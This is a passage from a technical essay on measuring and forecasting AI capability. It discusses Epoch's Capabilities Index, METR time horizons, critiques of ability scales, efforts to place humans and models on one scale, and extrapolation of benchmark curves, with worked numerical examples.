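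Real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers, and most versions of the theory add a number for this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, do the same for whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns log-odds back into a success rate. The formula began as a simpler picture, in which a model scores 0% when a benchmark is too hard and 100% when it is too easy, and the score rises in a straight line between the two. The logistic curve smooths the corners where that line meets 0% and 100%.

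Undoing σ gives the ability directly:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α(C − D), so C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each additional unit of ability adds α to the log-odds of the score, so the score changes more on a steeper benchmark, where α is larger.

Researchers can separate a model's ability from a test's difficulty by using a network of overlapping benchmarks, but not by using just one. As a hypothetical example, suppose an easy test has difficulty D = 0 and α = 1, which fixes the zero and the unit of the scale.

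| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| P | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Q | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| R | not tested | 88% | 4 |

On the easy test, P's ability is estimated at 2 and Q's at 3. Q scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 3. The log-odds of success on the hard test rose from −2 for P to 0 for Q, a gain of 2 for one unit of ability, so the test's steepness is 2. R scored 88%, which is 2 log-odds above the midpoint and therefore one unit of ability above 3. This puts R at 4, four units above O, although the two models never took the same test.

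An error in any link of the chain affects the estimates that depend on it. If Q had scored 97% instead of 95% on the easy test, which is nearly saturated, the same arithmetic would move R by a whole unit, to about 5. Epoch reduces this risk by using many links and requiring at least four benchmark results for each model.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They fitted every C, D and α together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The fit would be equally good if every ability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if all of them doubled while every α halved, so they had to choose a zero and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-5's estimated ability was 2.65. For the public index,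 which now uses 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Ho and colleagues admit several weaknesses. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. A single number also hides specialisation: Claude models do better than their ability score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight without adding information. Developers might also train for particular tests, but the measured effect was small, about two months of progress, and could be due to chance.

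### Fitting a time horizon

METR's time horizon looks like a different kind of measure because its unit is time. Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks: 66 single-step software tasks that take people up to 30 seconds (SWAA), 97 longer software tasks (HCAST), and the seven tasks of RE-Bench. Models tried each task about eight times. The researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had no natural pass mark, they used a score that represents human performance as the threshold. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.

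They then fitted this curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

The numbers h and β belong to the model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For 80% success, the log-odds must be 1.39, which gives:

80% horizon = h × e^(−1.39 ÷ β)

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five implies that β is about 0.86, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 36% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

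On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one. The data can't confirm this because there are reportedly too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed curve. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that the chance of success halves each time task length increases by a fixed amount. On that curve, the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% one, and the 99% horizon about 70 times shorter.

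METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, but it uses the logarithm of the horizon instead of ability and the logarithm of the task's length instead of difficulty.

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What the formula predicts | Score on a whole benchmark | Chance of success on one task |
| Ability | C | ln h |
| Difficulty | D, inferred from models' scores | ln t, taken from people's working times |
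| Steepness | α, one for each benchmark | β, one for each model |

A doubling of the time horizon is therefore a fixed step up an ability scale. With a slope of 0.86, it adds 0.6 log-odds to the model's chances on every task, short or long. The steps are equal across models only if the slope, β, is the same for all of them. Nguyen and Fithian find that assumption a reasonable simplification, because a version with one shared slope predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

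The two scales also agree in practice. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and it explained 85% of the variation. One doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 units on their original scale. That is roughly five points on the public scale, as in Naam's rule, though Epoch AI gives this figure only for the time of the index's launch.

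The advantage of the time horizon is that it measures task difficulty independently of AI results. A forecaster can state a target in hours before any model gets near it, whereas a target of "ECI 200" means nothing in itself. Ord's paper calls human time a common currency for very different kinds of task. It also points out that this measure has limits, since AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people find simple and quickly finish other work that would take people an extremely long time.

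The scale works only if each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so doublings there are easier than later ones. They also plotted the models' Rasch abilities without converting them into time and found that, once rescaled, they were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore show ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The flat stretch hardly affects a model's estimated ability, which depends on tasks of every length, but it greatly affects the conversion of that ability into minutes.

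### The argument that there is no good y-axis

In an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026, Lewis argues that "AI capability" has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which each extra unit always means the same gain in capability. A measurement requires two conversions, from the score to the thing the test measures, and from that to what we care about. If both work even roughly, a higher score probably means a better model, but comparing the sizes of gaps requires both to be almost exact. For example, a stopwatch measures running speed perfectly and faster footballers are somewhat better, but nobody would say that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football.

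He objects to ability scores because the assumed curve determines the size of the intervals between them. The logistic curve makes the step from 90% to 99% slightly larger than the one from 50% to 90%. A straight line between 0% and 100% would make it less than a quarter as large. The benchmark data don't show which is right. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line with flat ends, the share of variation in scores explained was 86.8%, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Data did settle a similar question in chess, where the logistic curve replaced the normal curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But there are far more chess games than AI benchmark results.

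Lewis thinks the choice between those curves makes little difference overall. He worries more about the assumption that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the fit can still rank the models but can't measure how far apart they are. Even a perfect Rasch scale would only have equal steps in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and we still wouldn't know how those steps convert into ability at mathematics or software work.

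The time horizon has a true zero and meaningful ratios, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But Lewis finds that horizons grow roughly exponentially with the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 80% would multiply the horizon by about 32. Part of the reason for this relationship is that every model attempts every task, so the total score already contains nearly all the information that the fitted curve uses.

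He suggests that the other part is that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for them, and that a more able person finishes in some constant fraction of the time. If that is right, steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth in hours, so the exponential curve reflects human working times as much as it reflects AI.

Treating hours as equal units of capability gives odd results. In the essay's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. On that scale, the 426-minute gain from one minor version is more progress than AI had made in its whole history up to and including Opus 4.5.

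This is a good objection to counting minutes, but it has little force against counting doublings. Going from 293 to 719 minutes takes 1.3 doublings, while going from the two seconds that Kwa and colleagues give for GPT-2 to 293 minutes takes about 13. If Lewis is right about human working times, the logarithm of the horizon is the more natural scale, and the working-week estimate uses it. His argument does weaken the popular claim that AI is improving exponentially. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the claim describes the lengths of tasks and can't be read as a statement about ability.

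### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute over scales matters in practice because the time per step depends on whether progress really accelerated. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the ability scores of the leading models, and the lines fit the data best when they met in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 after it, almost twice as fast. METR's horizons show a similar change in the same year.

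The test for acceleration is not very reliable. In simulated histories where progress never sped up, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The paper recommends treating a positive result as a reason to look for other evidence.

Lewis offers an explanation based on the tests. The benchmarks in Epoch's collection that came out from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so a given improvement changes the score more. The formula is supposed to correct for this, because a higher α reduces the inferred ability gain. But the correction works properly only if all the benchmarks follow the assumed curve and measure the same thing, and Lewis doubts both. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they arrived at about the same time as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they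 answer. The scale may therefore have come to give more weight to the skills these models were best at.

Lewis finds a similar join in METR's tasks. A SWAA task needs only one step to go right, while an HCAST task needs many. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. The same improvement therefore looks much larger once models have mastered the short tasks and begun on the long ones, and the overall score starts to climb faster at about that point. Kwa and colleagues also noted a jump in success rates between the two sets. When Lewis changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its horizon fell by about a quarter, though a better record should not lower it. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

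Some evidence goes against Lewis's account. When Kwa and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks, the trend from 2023 to 2025 still agreed with the trend since 2019, although growth was about 20% faster. Reasoning models were a real change in how companies trained AI, and every model that Ho and colleagues found advancing the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive. We would also see steeper benchmarks if AI had really accelerated and the formula had corrected for the tests as intended. WeirdML, a less steep benchmark, shows no acceleration, which fits his account, but it is only one benchmark.

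The acceleration is probably partly real and partly an effect of the tests, and nobody has separated the two. Forecasters can reduce the resulting error by measuring the remaining gap and the yearly gain on the same tests. If newer tests exaggerate the yearly gain, they also exaggerate the gap, and the two errors roughly cancel when we divide the gap by the gain. The errors may not cancel if the gap and the gain come from different sets of tests.

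### Epoch's case for equal steps

Epoch AI describes its index, the ECI, as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points.

The paper by Ho and colleagues gives some support for this. Estimated ability rises in a roughly straight line over time, and also with the logarithm of training compute, even though the fit uses neither dates nor compute. Ho and colleagues also dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and the yearly gain usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to the 0.55 from the full set.

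Stability and straight lines are good signs, but they don't show that the steps are equal. All 100 of those fits used the same logistic curve, so they would all share any distortion it causes. We also don't know that true ability rose in a straight line, and without knowing that, we can't use a straight line to confirm the scale.

People's impressions of new models provide a rough independent check on the index, and the index does badly on it. In a version of the fit that includes older models, GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61. The second jump is about 1.6 times the first, yet many people found it less impressive. The paper reporting the fit suggests that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that it has limited data on early models. Both explanations are plausible. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals between scores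 come from the assumptions of the fit and were never likely to match anyone's impressions.

The replies to his essay mostly accept the criticism. One commenter wrote that almost everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another pointed out that temperature scales also took a long time to settle, and that engineers manage with imperfect measures by testing whether those measures predict specific outcomes. Lewis prefers money, which at least measures something people want. But a trend isn't safe to extend just because its unit is meaningful. The first commenter noted that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue would make it equal to the rest of the world's output in about three years.

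### Which claims survive

Claims about which model is better depend least on the choice of scale. If one model scores well above another on the ECI or on METR's tasks, it is very probably better at most similar work, though a specialised model can be an exception.

Some comparisons between gaps also hold when the scale changes. Lewis grants that we can often tell a large difference from a small one without an exact scale. In the main fit by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 and 0.14 above o3. The first gap would be larger under almost any reasonable curve, but it is 7.5 times as large only if the logistic curve is right.

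Shares and multiples of capability are not meaningful on the ECI because its zero is arbitrary. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, and no score is halfway to human level unless someone first chooses a starting point. Vaintrob advises against any "fraction of the way" claim based on ordinary benchmark scores and suggests tracking particular milestones instead.

A count of steps falls between these cases. It needs a scale on which the steps ahead are about as hard as the steps used to measure the speed, but the scale doesn't have to be true of capability in general. For time horizons, a forecaster can check this by plotting the difficulty of tasks for AI against human working time, as Nguyen and Fithian did, and looking for flat or steep stretches. The check is limited to the range of the tasks, and METR's longest take about 30 hours, so no one has tested whether the doublings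 are equal even as far as a 40-hour working week.

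## Placing people and models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares only AI models. In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a study that adds people. The Lab entered each level of human performance, from average human to top performer, in the data as one more test-taker. The domain expert, for instance, has two scores on GPQA Diamond and one on MMLU. The fitting program processes these scores exactly as it does a model's, so the expert's estimated ability is on the same scale as GPT-5's.

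| Test-taker | Ability | Position among models |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 | The strongest model in the data |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

These numbers come from the Lab's own fit, which leaves out eight benchmarks and sets zero at the difficulty of ScienceQA, a school science test, instead of WinoGrande. They are not on the same scale as the scores from Ho and colleagues, who put GPT-5 at 2.65.

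### Thirty months from expert to top performer

To get dates, the Lab drew a straight line through the abilities of the three best models at each point in time. The line passes the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. It therefore rose by 1.00 unit in the 15 months between the last two crossings, or 0.8 units a year. The top performer is 1.99 units above the domain expert:

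1.99 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.5 years, or about 30 months

Thirty months after May 2025 is November 2027. Without this rounding, the Lab projects October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

Few people have a feel for the size of one unit on this scale. Ho and colleagues suggest counting in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", since many people have used both models. Claude 3 Opus can stand in for GPT-4 on the Lab's scale, because Epoch AI gives the two almost the same ECI (126.5 for Claude 3 Opus and 126.2 for GPT-4). Claude 3 Opus is just above the skilled generalist's 1.54, which makes the jump to GPT-5 about 1.27 units. The top performer is 1.72 units above GPT-5, or about 1.35 jumps.

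The date depends on how long a jump takes, and the available figures disagree:

| Pace | Months per jump | Top performer reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 as it happened (March 2023 to August 2025) | 29 | November 2028 |
| Trend in Ho and colleagues (0.55 of their units a year) | 23 | March 2028 |
| Leading ECI scores since September 2024 (14 points a year) | 20 | November 2027 |
| The Lab's line (0.8 units a year) | 19 | October 2027 |

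The Lab's line is the fastest of the four, probably in part because it follows three models instead of one. GPT-4 was already close to the skilled generalist's level in March 2023, eleven months before the line got there. Some of the line's early rise therefore probably came from other models catching up with GPT-4, which doesn't bring AI any closer to the top performer. But the best models have since improved faster. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The Lab's pace is therefore a fair estimate for recent years, even if it overstates how fast the best single model improved before then.

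Newer models fit the projection so far. One unit on the Lab's scale equals about 18.5 ECI points, which puts the committee of experts at about 153. Gemini 3 Pro reached that score in November 2025. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That is half a jump above GPT-5. About 0.8 of a jump remains, which would take 17 months at the recent pace, so the projected date is still November 2027.

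The latest figure is harder to use because it appears to come from a different fit. Globaia, which compiles other organisations' data, puts the best capability score at 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The conversion above puts the top performer at about 182, which would leave only eight points, but Globaia has GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126. Measuring the gap in GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps instead of points makes some allowance for the change of scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes GPT-5 at 150 in every fit, so on the earlier scale a jump is 24 points and the top performer is about 1.33 jumps above GPT-5. If Globaia's series does the same, a jump on its scale is 28 points, and Fable 5.2 is about 0.86 of a jump above GPT-5. That leaves about half a jump, or ten months, which gives September 2027.

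### Two scores hold up the top level

All these dates depend on the top performer being at 4.53. The Lab states that its interval doesn't allow for uncertainty about this level, which is based on two published scores. These are a top player's 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and the three-time olympiad medallist's 90% on the hardest MATH problems.

A small change in scores like these can change the level a lot. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 log-odds, and the effect on ability depends on how steep the benchmark is. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.08 per ECI point for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If one score alone set the level, that increase would raise it by 9 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and by under 4 on one with ARC-AGI's. At 14 points a year, the delay would be eight months in the first case and three in the second, while the Lab's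 whole interval is ten months wide.

It's also unclear who belongs at which level. In its second study, written in late August 2026, the Lab moved the olympiad medallist down from top performer to domain expert. The top performer kept the GeoBench score and gained a score of 94.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. That was the best result by any human rater. The Lab also moved the 89.8% on MMLU from domain experts to a new level for the best high-school students, because the figure is an estimate based on the 95th percentile of student results. These changes are sensible, but "top performer" described different people in March and in August.

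The committee of experts has a similar problem. One of its two scores in the March study is 79.6% on PRBench Finance, a set of professional finance tasks. That figure is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another, and no committee took the test.

### The eight tests that the Lab removed

The Lab removed the benchmarks ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande because they are easy for people. Researchers built some of them around tasks that are trivial for people but hard for AI. When the Lab put them back, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

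A rough calculation shows how this happens. Epoch AI puts the difficulty of ARC-AGI at 145.4. Crowd workers averaged 77% on its grid puzzles, or 1.2 in log-odds. Dividing 1.2 by the slope of 0.21 puts the workers about 6 points above that difficulty, at an ECI of 151, just ahead of GPT-5. The Lab's score of 0.55 for the average human, from technical tests, converts to about 108, roughly the level of open models from 2023. The two estimates for average people differ by 43 points, about three years of AI progress at the current pace.

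Experts gain much less from the easy tests because researchers rarely give those tests to experts. Most of the data on skilled generalists comes from hard science questions, such as those in GPQA Diamond. To fill this gap, the Lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% on any test where average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, though the average human still ranked higher than seems plausible. The Lab suspects that missing data also causes the remaining error, since nobody has given the hardest tests to average people.

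More data would probably put the human levels in the right order, but the scores would still conflict. On a scale that ranks tests by how hard they are for AI, no single level of ability can produce human scores of both 77% on ARC-AGI and 34.5% on MMLU.

Removing the eight tests is reasonable if we want to know how AI does on technical examinations. But it also removes many of the tests on which people had the clearest lead, so the measured gap is smaller than it would be with every test included. A reader of the Lab's post objected that models can't have overtaken average people and experts in any ordinary sense, because employers still hire both. The Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had done worse than the leading models. It agreed that the result, that AI passed domain experts in May 2025, covers only closed-ended test questions and doesn't mean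 that a model can replace an expert at work.

### Does one number work even for models?

Ho and colleagues gave each model a single ability score to see whether the simplest version would give useful results. It mostly does for comparing models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a model's ability score accounts for 81% of the variation on average.

In more than a century of research, psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to 19 AI models on five benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Much of that is because companies usually make new models better at everything than older ones, a trend that has no equivalent in a sample of people.

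The factor seems to be weakening. On four of those benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The newer models seem to differ on a second dimension, with long chains of reasoning at one end and broad recall at the other. This evidence is thin, because the 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation could also explain part of the drop. Once every model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with results on other tests.

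People fit a single scale of this kind even less well than models do. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Human experts are specialised in the same way, since a first-rate chemist may know little law and write no code. An ECI-style score for "the domain expert" avoids this problem only because researchers test experts in their own fields.

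### Four skills instead of one

The Lab's second study gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, which set how much each ability counts towards its score:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing.

To see what this adds, suppose there are only two skills and no guessing. A model has a skill level of 4 in science and 1 in puzzles, and a chemist has 2 in science and 3 in puzzles. All three tests have a difficulty of 2.

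| Weights (science, puzzles) | Model | Chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 and 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 62% | 62% |

The model is ahead on the science test, behind on the puzzles and level on the mixed test. A single ability can't reproduce the first two rows, because it would put the same test-taker ahead on both.

Using four skills instead of a single ability clearly improves the predictions. The Lab calculated the log probability that each version gave to scores left out of the fit, and it was about 1,000 higher with four skills (standard error 33). This is the best evidence in either study that people and models have different relative strengths. It hardly depends on the Lab's further assumptions, because dropping them lowered the log probability by only about 107.

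The estimated human levels depend heavily on those assumptions, though. The table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6% full, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities, so many different arrangements fit the data equally well. When the Lab ran the fit without further assumptions, the runs produced two different sets of skills.

The Lab therefore added two assumptions. It required some human levels to be at least as good as others on every skill, so that a domain expert can't be worse than a skilled generalist, nor a committee worse than its members. It also nudged each new release in a model family to be better than the last, by more if a longer time had passed. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills, but they still split six to four over where the people belong. Here are the results for late August 2026:

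| Skill and typical tests | Best models (six runs) | Projection (six runs) | The other four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: GPQA, FrontierMath, and WMDP's questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human level | Already passed | Almost the same |
| Agentic Capabilities: long tasks, as in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | About level with the skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 | Models soon past every human level |
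| Fluid Intelligence: abstract puzzles, as in ARC-AGI and VPCT | Above the average human, about level with the skilled generalist | Domain expert in spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 | Models still below the average human |
| Legacy QA: older question-answering tests | Below people | None | Human levels higher still |

The human lead on Legacy QA means little because the tests that define this skill have not been run on the current leading models. The last models tested, from mid-2024 or earlier, already scored around 90%.

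The two solutions fit the scores equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer either. On average, the four runs put the human levels 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.71 higher on Fluid Intelligence. For comparison, the Lab generally used a model in its forecasts only if the uncertainty in the model's ability was below 0.33 units. Switching solutions moves the projected dates by a few months to years, depending on the skill and the level.

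The Lab bases its headline dates on the majority, six runs out of ten, but this doesn't mean the majority has a 60% chance of being right, because where a run ends up can depend on where it started. Even within the majority, the 95% ranges for some crossings extend to 2035.

### Where the human levels come from

Which tests people took helps explain the split. SWE-Bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index and GBAEval define Agentic Capabilities most closely, and the Lab has no human score on any of them. It has a few human scores on related tasks, such as the 72.4% that computer science students got on OSWorld, a test of using unfamiliar software. So the committee's level, and the mid-2027 date that depends on it, come largely from the ordering rule and from tests of other abilities.

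On the tests that define Fluid Intelligence, the Lab has scores for average people and skilled generalists, but none for domain experts or top performers. The rule places experts at or above generalists on abstract puzzles, which may be correct, but it doesn't set the size of the gap. The date when AI passes the average human is based on a comparison with people who took the tests, while the dates for experts and top performers depend mostly on how the fit spaced the levels.

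The scientific skill has the best human data. Specialists with doctorates in the subject got 43% on the WMDP chemistry questions and 61% on the biology ones, compared with 81% and 88% for the best models. On GPQA Diamond, specialists got 81% and the best models got 95%. The Lab estimates an 85% to 95% probability that models have passed each human level on this skill.

This seems to contradict the March study, in which the top performer on technical tests was 1.72 units above GPT-5. Better models explain some of the change, but the estimate for the top performer also no longer includes the medallist's MATH score. It is now based on photographs and general reasoning tasks, which show little about how the best scientists would do on a science test. The evidence for "above every human level" is therefore strong for ordinary specialists but weak for the best people in a field.

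Even when the comparison is with specialists, the result only measures performance on exams. The fit puts every model released since 2023 above the human levels on this skill, but hardly anyone thinks the models of 2023 were better scientists than people with doctorates. The Lab attributes this to the tests rewarding recall across a whole field, while a specialist knows one part of it well.

### Scales that start from human abilities

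Other researchers have tried not to fit people into data collected mainly to compare models. In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published nine AI Capability Indicators. Each indicator describes one area, such as language, on a scale of five levels, the highest of which is full human equivalence. OECD staff and more than 50 outside experts placed the AI systems of that time between levels 2 and 3.

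For language, the OECD put the most advanced models at roughly level 3, because they had wide knowledge but struggled with reasoning and with learning anything new after training. It put Apple's Siri at level 2. These levels are easier to understand than an ability score of 2.54, but they only rank systems, so they can't be used to count steps of improvement. The placements are also eighteen months old.

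In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou and colleagues use an automated method with 18 rubrics to rate what each task demands, then profile each AI system's strengths and limits. In principle, this suits comparisons with people better than the Lab's method, because a task's demands don't change when more models or groups of volunteers are added to the data. People would still need to take the tasks.

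### Which gap?

The made-up chemist and model were level on a test that weighted science and puzzles equally. The model would have scored higher than the chemist with more weight on science and lower with more weight on puzzles. The single gap in the March study is also a weighted average, with weights set by the choice of benchmarks. When the Lab separates the skills, models are ahead of specialists on one and still behind them on another.

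The four-skill formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, as knowledge often can on a test. At work, a person who knows everything about a project may still not finish it if they can't deal with an unfamiliar problem. The Lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge. So neither study can estimate the gap for work limited by the weakest skill.

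Reports on the newest models suggest that they fall short at this kind of work. The two models that lead the ECI are among the six that Hong found below Epoch AI's standard for an employee. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a game console. With no public instructions, it worked out how to control the device and wrote six games for it. He calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he still finds it well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These are one user's trials, but they are consistent with the Lab's finding that a very high average can hide a weak skill.

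The date by which models will have passed top performers on every skill is the date of the latest crossing. In the majority solution, that is mid-2028, for Fluid Intelligence, and the minority solution raises the human levels on that skill further. The actual crossing may come sooner. The Lab finished its fit just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which beat the human baseline on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous harness. However, the study has no score for the best puzzle-solvers on any test of this kind.

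## Extrapolating benchmark results: straight line, exponential or S-curve

A forecaster can estimate when AI will match people on one test without putting people and models on a common ability scale. The method is to draw a curve through the best AI scores on that test and extend it to the human baseline:

1. Plot each record score against the date when it appeared, and ignore later models that scored lower.
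2. Choose a shape for the curve. A straight line adds the same number of points every month, and an exponential multiplies the score by the same factor. An S-curve starts like an exponential and then flattens out below a ceiling.
3. Fix the floor (the score from guessing) and the ceiling (the score that a perfect test-taker would get, given any mistakes in the official answers).
4. Extend the curve to the human baseline and read off the date.
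5. Fit the curve again without the latest results, and see how well it predicts them.

The choice of shape can matter a great deal even over one year. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that specialists wrote in their own academic fields. Sarma and colleagues give a score of about 8% for OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to take it, and 37% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those results came out about ten months apart, in January and November 2025. Here is what each curve, drawn through just those two points, predicts for November 2026:

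| Curve | Growth over the ten months | Prediction for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.9 points a month | 72% |
| Exponential | 4.6-fold in total | 232% |
| S-curve from 0% to 100% | 0.19 log-odds a month | 85% |

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's figure. The straight line comes closest to this score, while the exponential predicts an impossible one. Fable 5.2 could use tools such as web search, which usually raise scores on this exam, so its score without them would probably be further below the S-curve.

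### Why early scores can't show the ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is:

score = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling and k sets how fast the score rises towards it. The turning point, t₀, is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling and the monthly gains start to shrink. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds of the score equal k(t − t₀), so they rise by k every month. Extending log-odds in a straight line therefore assumes an S-curve that levels off at 100%.

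Long before the turning point, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to:

score ≈ L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

This is an ordinary exponential. The ceiling and the turning point appear only in the product L × e^(−kt₀), so the early scores can't separate them. A curve with half the ceiling and a slightly earlier turning point gives almost the same scores. In this made-up example, all three curves start at 0.7% and grow about 2.7-fold a year at first:

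| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | S-curve with a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 13.5% | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 26.9% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 | over 100% | 95.3% | 48.8% |

In year 3, the two S-curves are 1.2 points apart. One problem on a 48-problem test is worth 2.1 points, so nobody could tell from the scores which curve the models were on. The lower curve has passed its turning point by the time the difference is obvious.

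Estimates of the ceiling can be wrong even when most of the curve is visible. Krakauer fitted several shapes to the record scores on five benchmarks, using results up to December 2025. He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The clearest result was for GPQA Diamond, where an S-curve with a ceiling of 92% fitted much better than a straight line. By August 2026, the best models had scored 95%. For HumanEval, a coding test, the best-fitting curve had an impossible ceiling of 104%. On two sets of mathematics problems, a straight line fitted best. Each fit used only seven to ten points, so these failures aren't surprising. Checking the questions is a safer way to work out the ceiling than inferring it from the curve.

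### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. No group of people has set a human baseline for Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, so the target here is the maximum score.

| Date | Model | Original problems | Corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | |
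| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 59% |
| May 2026 | Best score to date | 48% | |
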